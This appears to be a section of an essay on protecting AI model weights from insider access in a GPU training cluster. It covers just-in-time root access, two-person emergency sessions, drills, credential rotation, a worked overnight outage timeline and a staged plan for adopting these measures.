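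Such a company should reduce the work that has to be done at night. The on-call engineer can drain servers, restart jobs and bring in standby servers without anyone's approval, because none of these actions lets her read the weights. Everything else waits until morning unless the whole cluster is down. Someone on the security team or in an office in another time zone can approve the rare exceptions.

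The approval system may also fail. It should then refuse requests, or an attacker could get in by crashing it. During an outage, Google's engineers can contact the team that runs the system, or ask to act alone with a written justification, which should probably alert the security team. Letting one engineer act alone seems to protect weights too little. A company can require a second person even then, through a route that doesn't depend on the approval system.

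### Emergency access

Emergency access gives full control when the normal tools have failed, and the company has to design it before removing anyone's root access. The following arrangement would suit the hypothetical company.

Three platform engineers and three security team members, spread over two sites, hold emergency access. Opening a session takes one person from each team. Each holder has a physical security key that works without the company's login system, the approval system or the cluster's own network. Google's 2019 outage shows why independence from the network matters, since emergency tools are of little use if they depend on the system that has failed.

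Apple points out that limits on emergency access are hard to enforce while someone is using it. An administrator backing up a server during an outage might copy private data by accident. The hypothetical company therefore cuts off access to the weights before it opens the emergency session. The storage system and key service, which other people run, reject all requests from the cluster, and the security team switches off the GPU servers over a separate management network.

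Stopping everything often adds little disruption, because the outage has already stopped the training run. Lablup's cluster lost about an hour per failure on average, and loading a checkpoint after a restart took 33 minutes. If the run is still working, it can save a checkpoint first and lose little more than the loading time. If a public inference service has to stay up, the emergency session can reach the weights, so both holders must be present throughout.

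Opening a session also alerts the security team's duty officer and a senior manager outside both teams. The gateway records everything, and access ends after two hours unless both holders renew it.

The company tests this every three months on a test cluster and twice a year on the real one, during planned maintenance. Each drill begins with the login and approval systems switched off, because a drill in which everything else works proves very little. The testers also check that the alarm reaches a person who responds to it. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest counting how often people use emergency procedures when there is no emergency, since a high count usually means a tool is missing.

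After an emergency session, people who took no part in it replace every credential it could have exposed. On a control-plane machine, that means the storage keys in Kubernetes' database, the keys that sign service accounts' tokens, any administrator certificates and, if the machine held it, Slurm's shared key. Kubernetes can't revoke individual certificates, so any issued through the emergency route should expire within hours.

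### One outage from alert to closure

Suppose the 128-server training run stops at 02:10 because a GPU has dropped off its server's internal connection. The diagnostic tool identifies the server within a minute. The repair program tries to replace the server with a standby, but the Kubernetes API server doesn't respond because the disk that holds its database is full. After three attempts, the program pages the on-call engineer.

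She does not have root access. At 02:20 she sees on her health display that the disk is full and tries the tool that restarts the API server, but it doesn't work. No tool exists for freeing disk space, so she requests an hour of root on the control-plane machine. That request also fails, because the approval system runs on the same cluster.

At 02:35 she calls two emergency holders, one from each team, and they open a session with their security keys. The duty officer phones both to confirm that this is intentional. Storage stops accepting requests from the cluster, and the security team switches off the GPU servers. The shutdown loses no work because the run had already stopped and would have had to restart from its last checkpoint.

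The holders log in through the gateway at 02:50, one typing and the other watching. They free space on the disk, repair the database and have the API server running by 03:20, then close the session. Two other engineers use a prepared script to replace the exposed credentials, which takes half an hour. At 03:50 the servers restart from their normal image, with the standby in place of the broken one. The checkpoint takes 33 minutes to load, and training resumes at about 04:25.

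An engineer with permanent root might have started on the disk at 02:20 and had the run going again by about 03:25. The extra controls therefore delayed the run by about an hour. On 1,024 GPUs, at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that delay cost roughly $3,000, and such events should be rare.

The next morning, the broken server goes through the maintenance sequence and a technician replaces its GPU. Someone from outside both teams compares the gateway's recording with the holders' account of the night. The company moves the approval system to separate machines and builds a tool that frees space on the database disk, so that the same fault won't require emergency access again. It closes the incident once it has tested the tool and the repaired server has returned to the pool.

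### An order of adoption

A company shouldn't do all of this at once. It can begin with measures that interrupt nothing and remove powers only after their replacements have worked for a while:

1. List everyone who can reach the weights, start sending logs to a system that cluster administrators don't control, and count how often each person uses root and for what.
2. Remove access that nobody has used for three months, beginning with people who have changed teams. Keep a quick way to restore it, in case a rare task depended on it.
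3. Build tools for the commonest tasks on the list and let engineers use them while they still have root. Each root login for a task that already has a tool is a reason to improve the tool.
4. Set up emergency access and run the first drills.
5. Add standby servers and introduce the maintenance sequence one server at a time, as servers fail.
6. Replace permanent root with just-in-time access, first on test clusters, then on inference servers and finally on training servers.
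7. Remove remote login from the images of inference servers, and later from the hosts of training servers.

New node images don't have to cause extra downtime. ByteDance holds non-urgent code changes until the next failure, or for a set period such as 24 hours if nothing fails. An operator can install new images the same way, as long as old and new versions can work side by side.

Steps 5 and 6 shrink the top tier the most. At the hypothetical company, 76 people were left in it, 60 of them because they have root. If those 60 get root only on emptied servers, the tier shrinks to the six emergency holders and the 16 people who approve Slurm's scripts or run the login system and checkpoint storage. The company also has to count whoever maintains the repair program, the tools and the approval system. If that is another eight people, the total is 30.

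To judge progress, Czapiński and Wolafka suggest tracking how many people are in the groups with direct access to live systems, and how often safety checks refuse a request. If membership falls but emergency sessions become more frequent, the company has removed access faster than it has replaced it, and should build more tools before removing any more.
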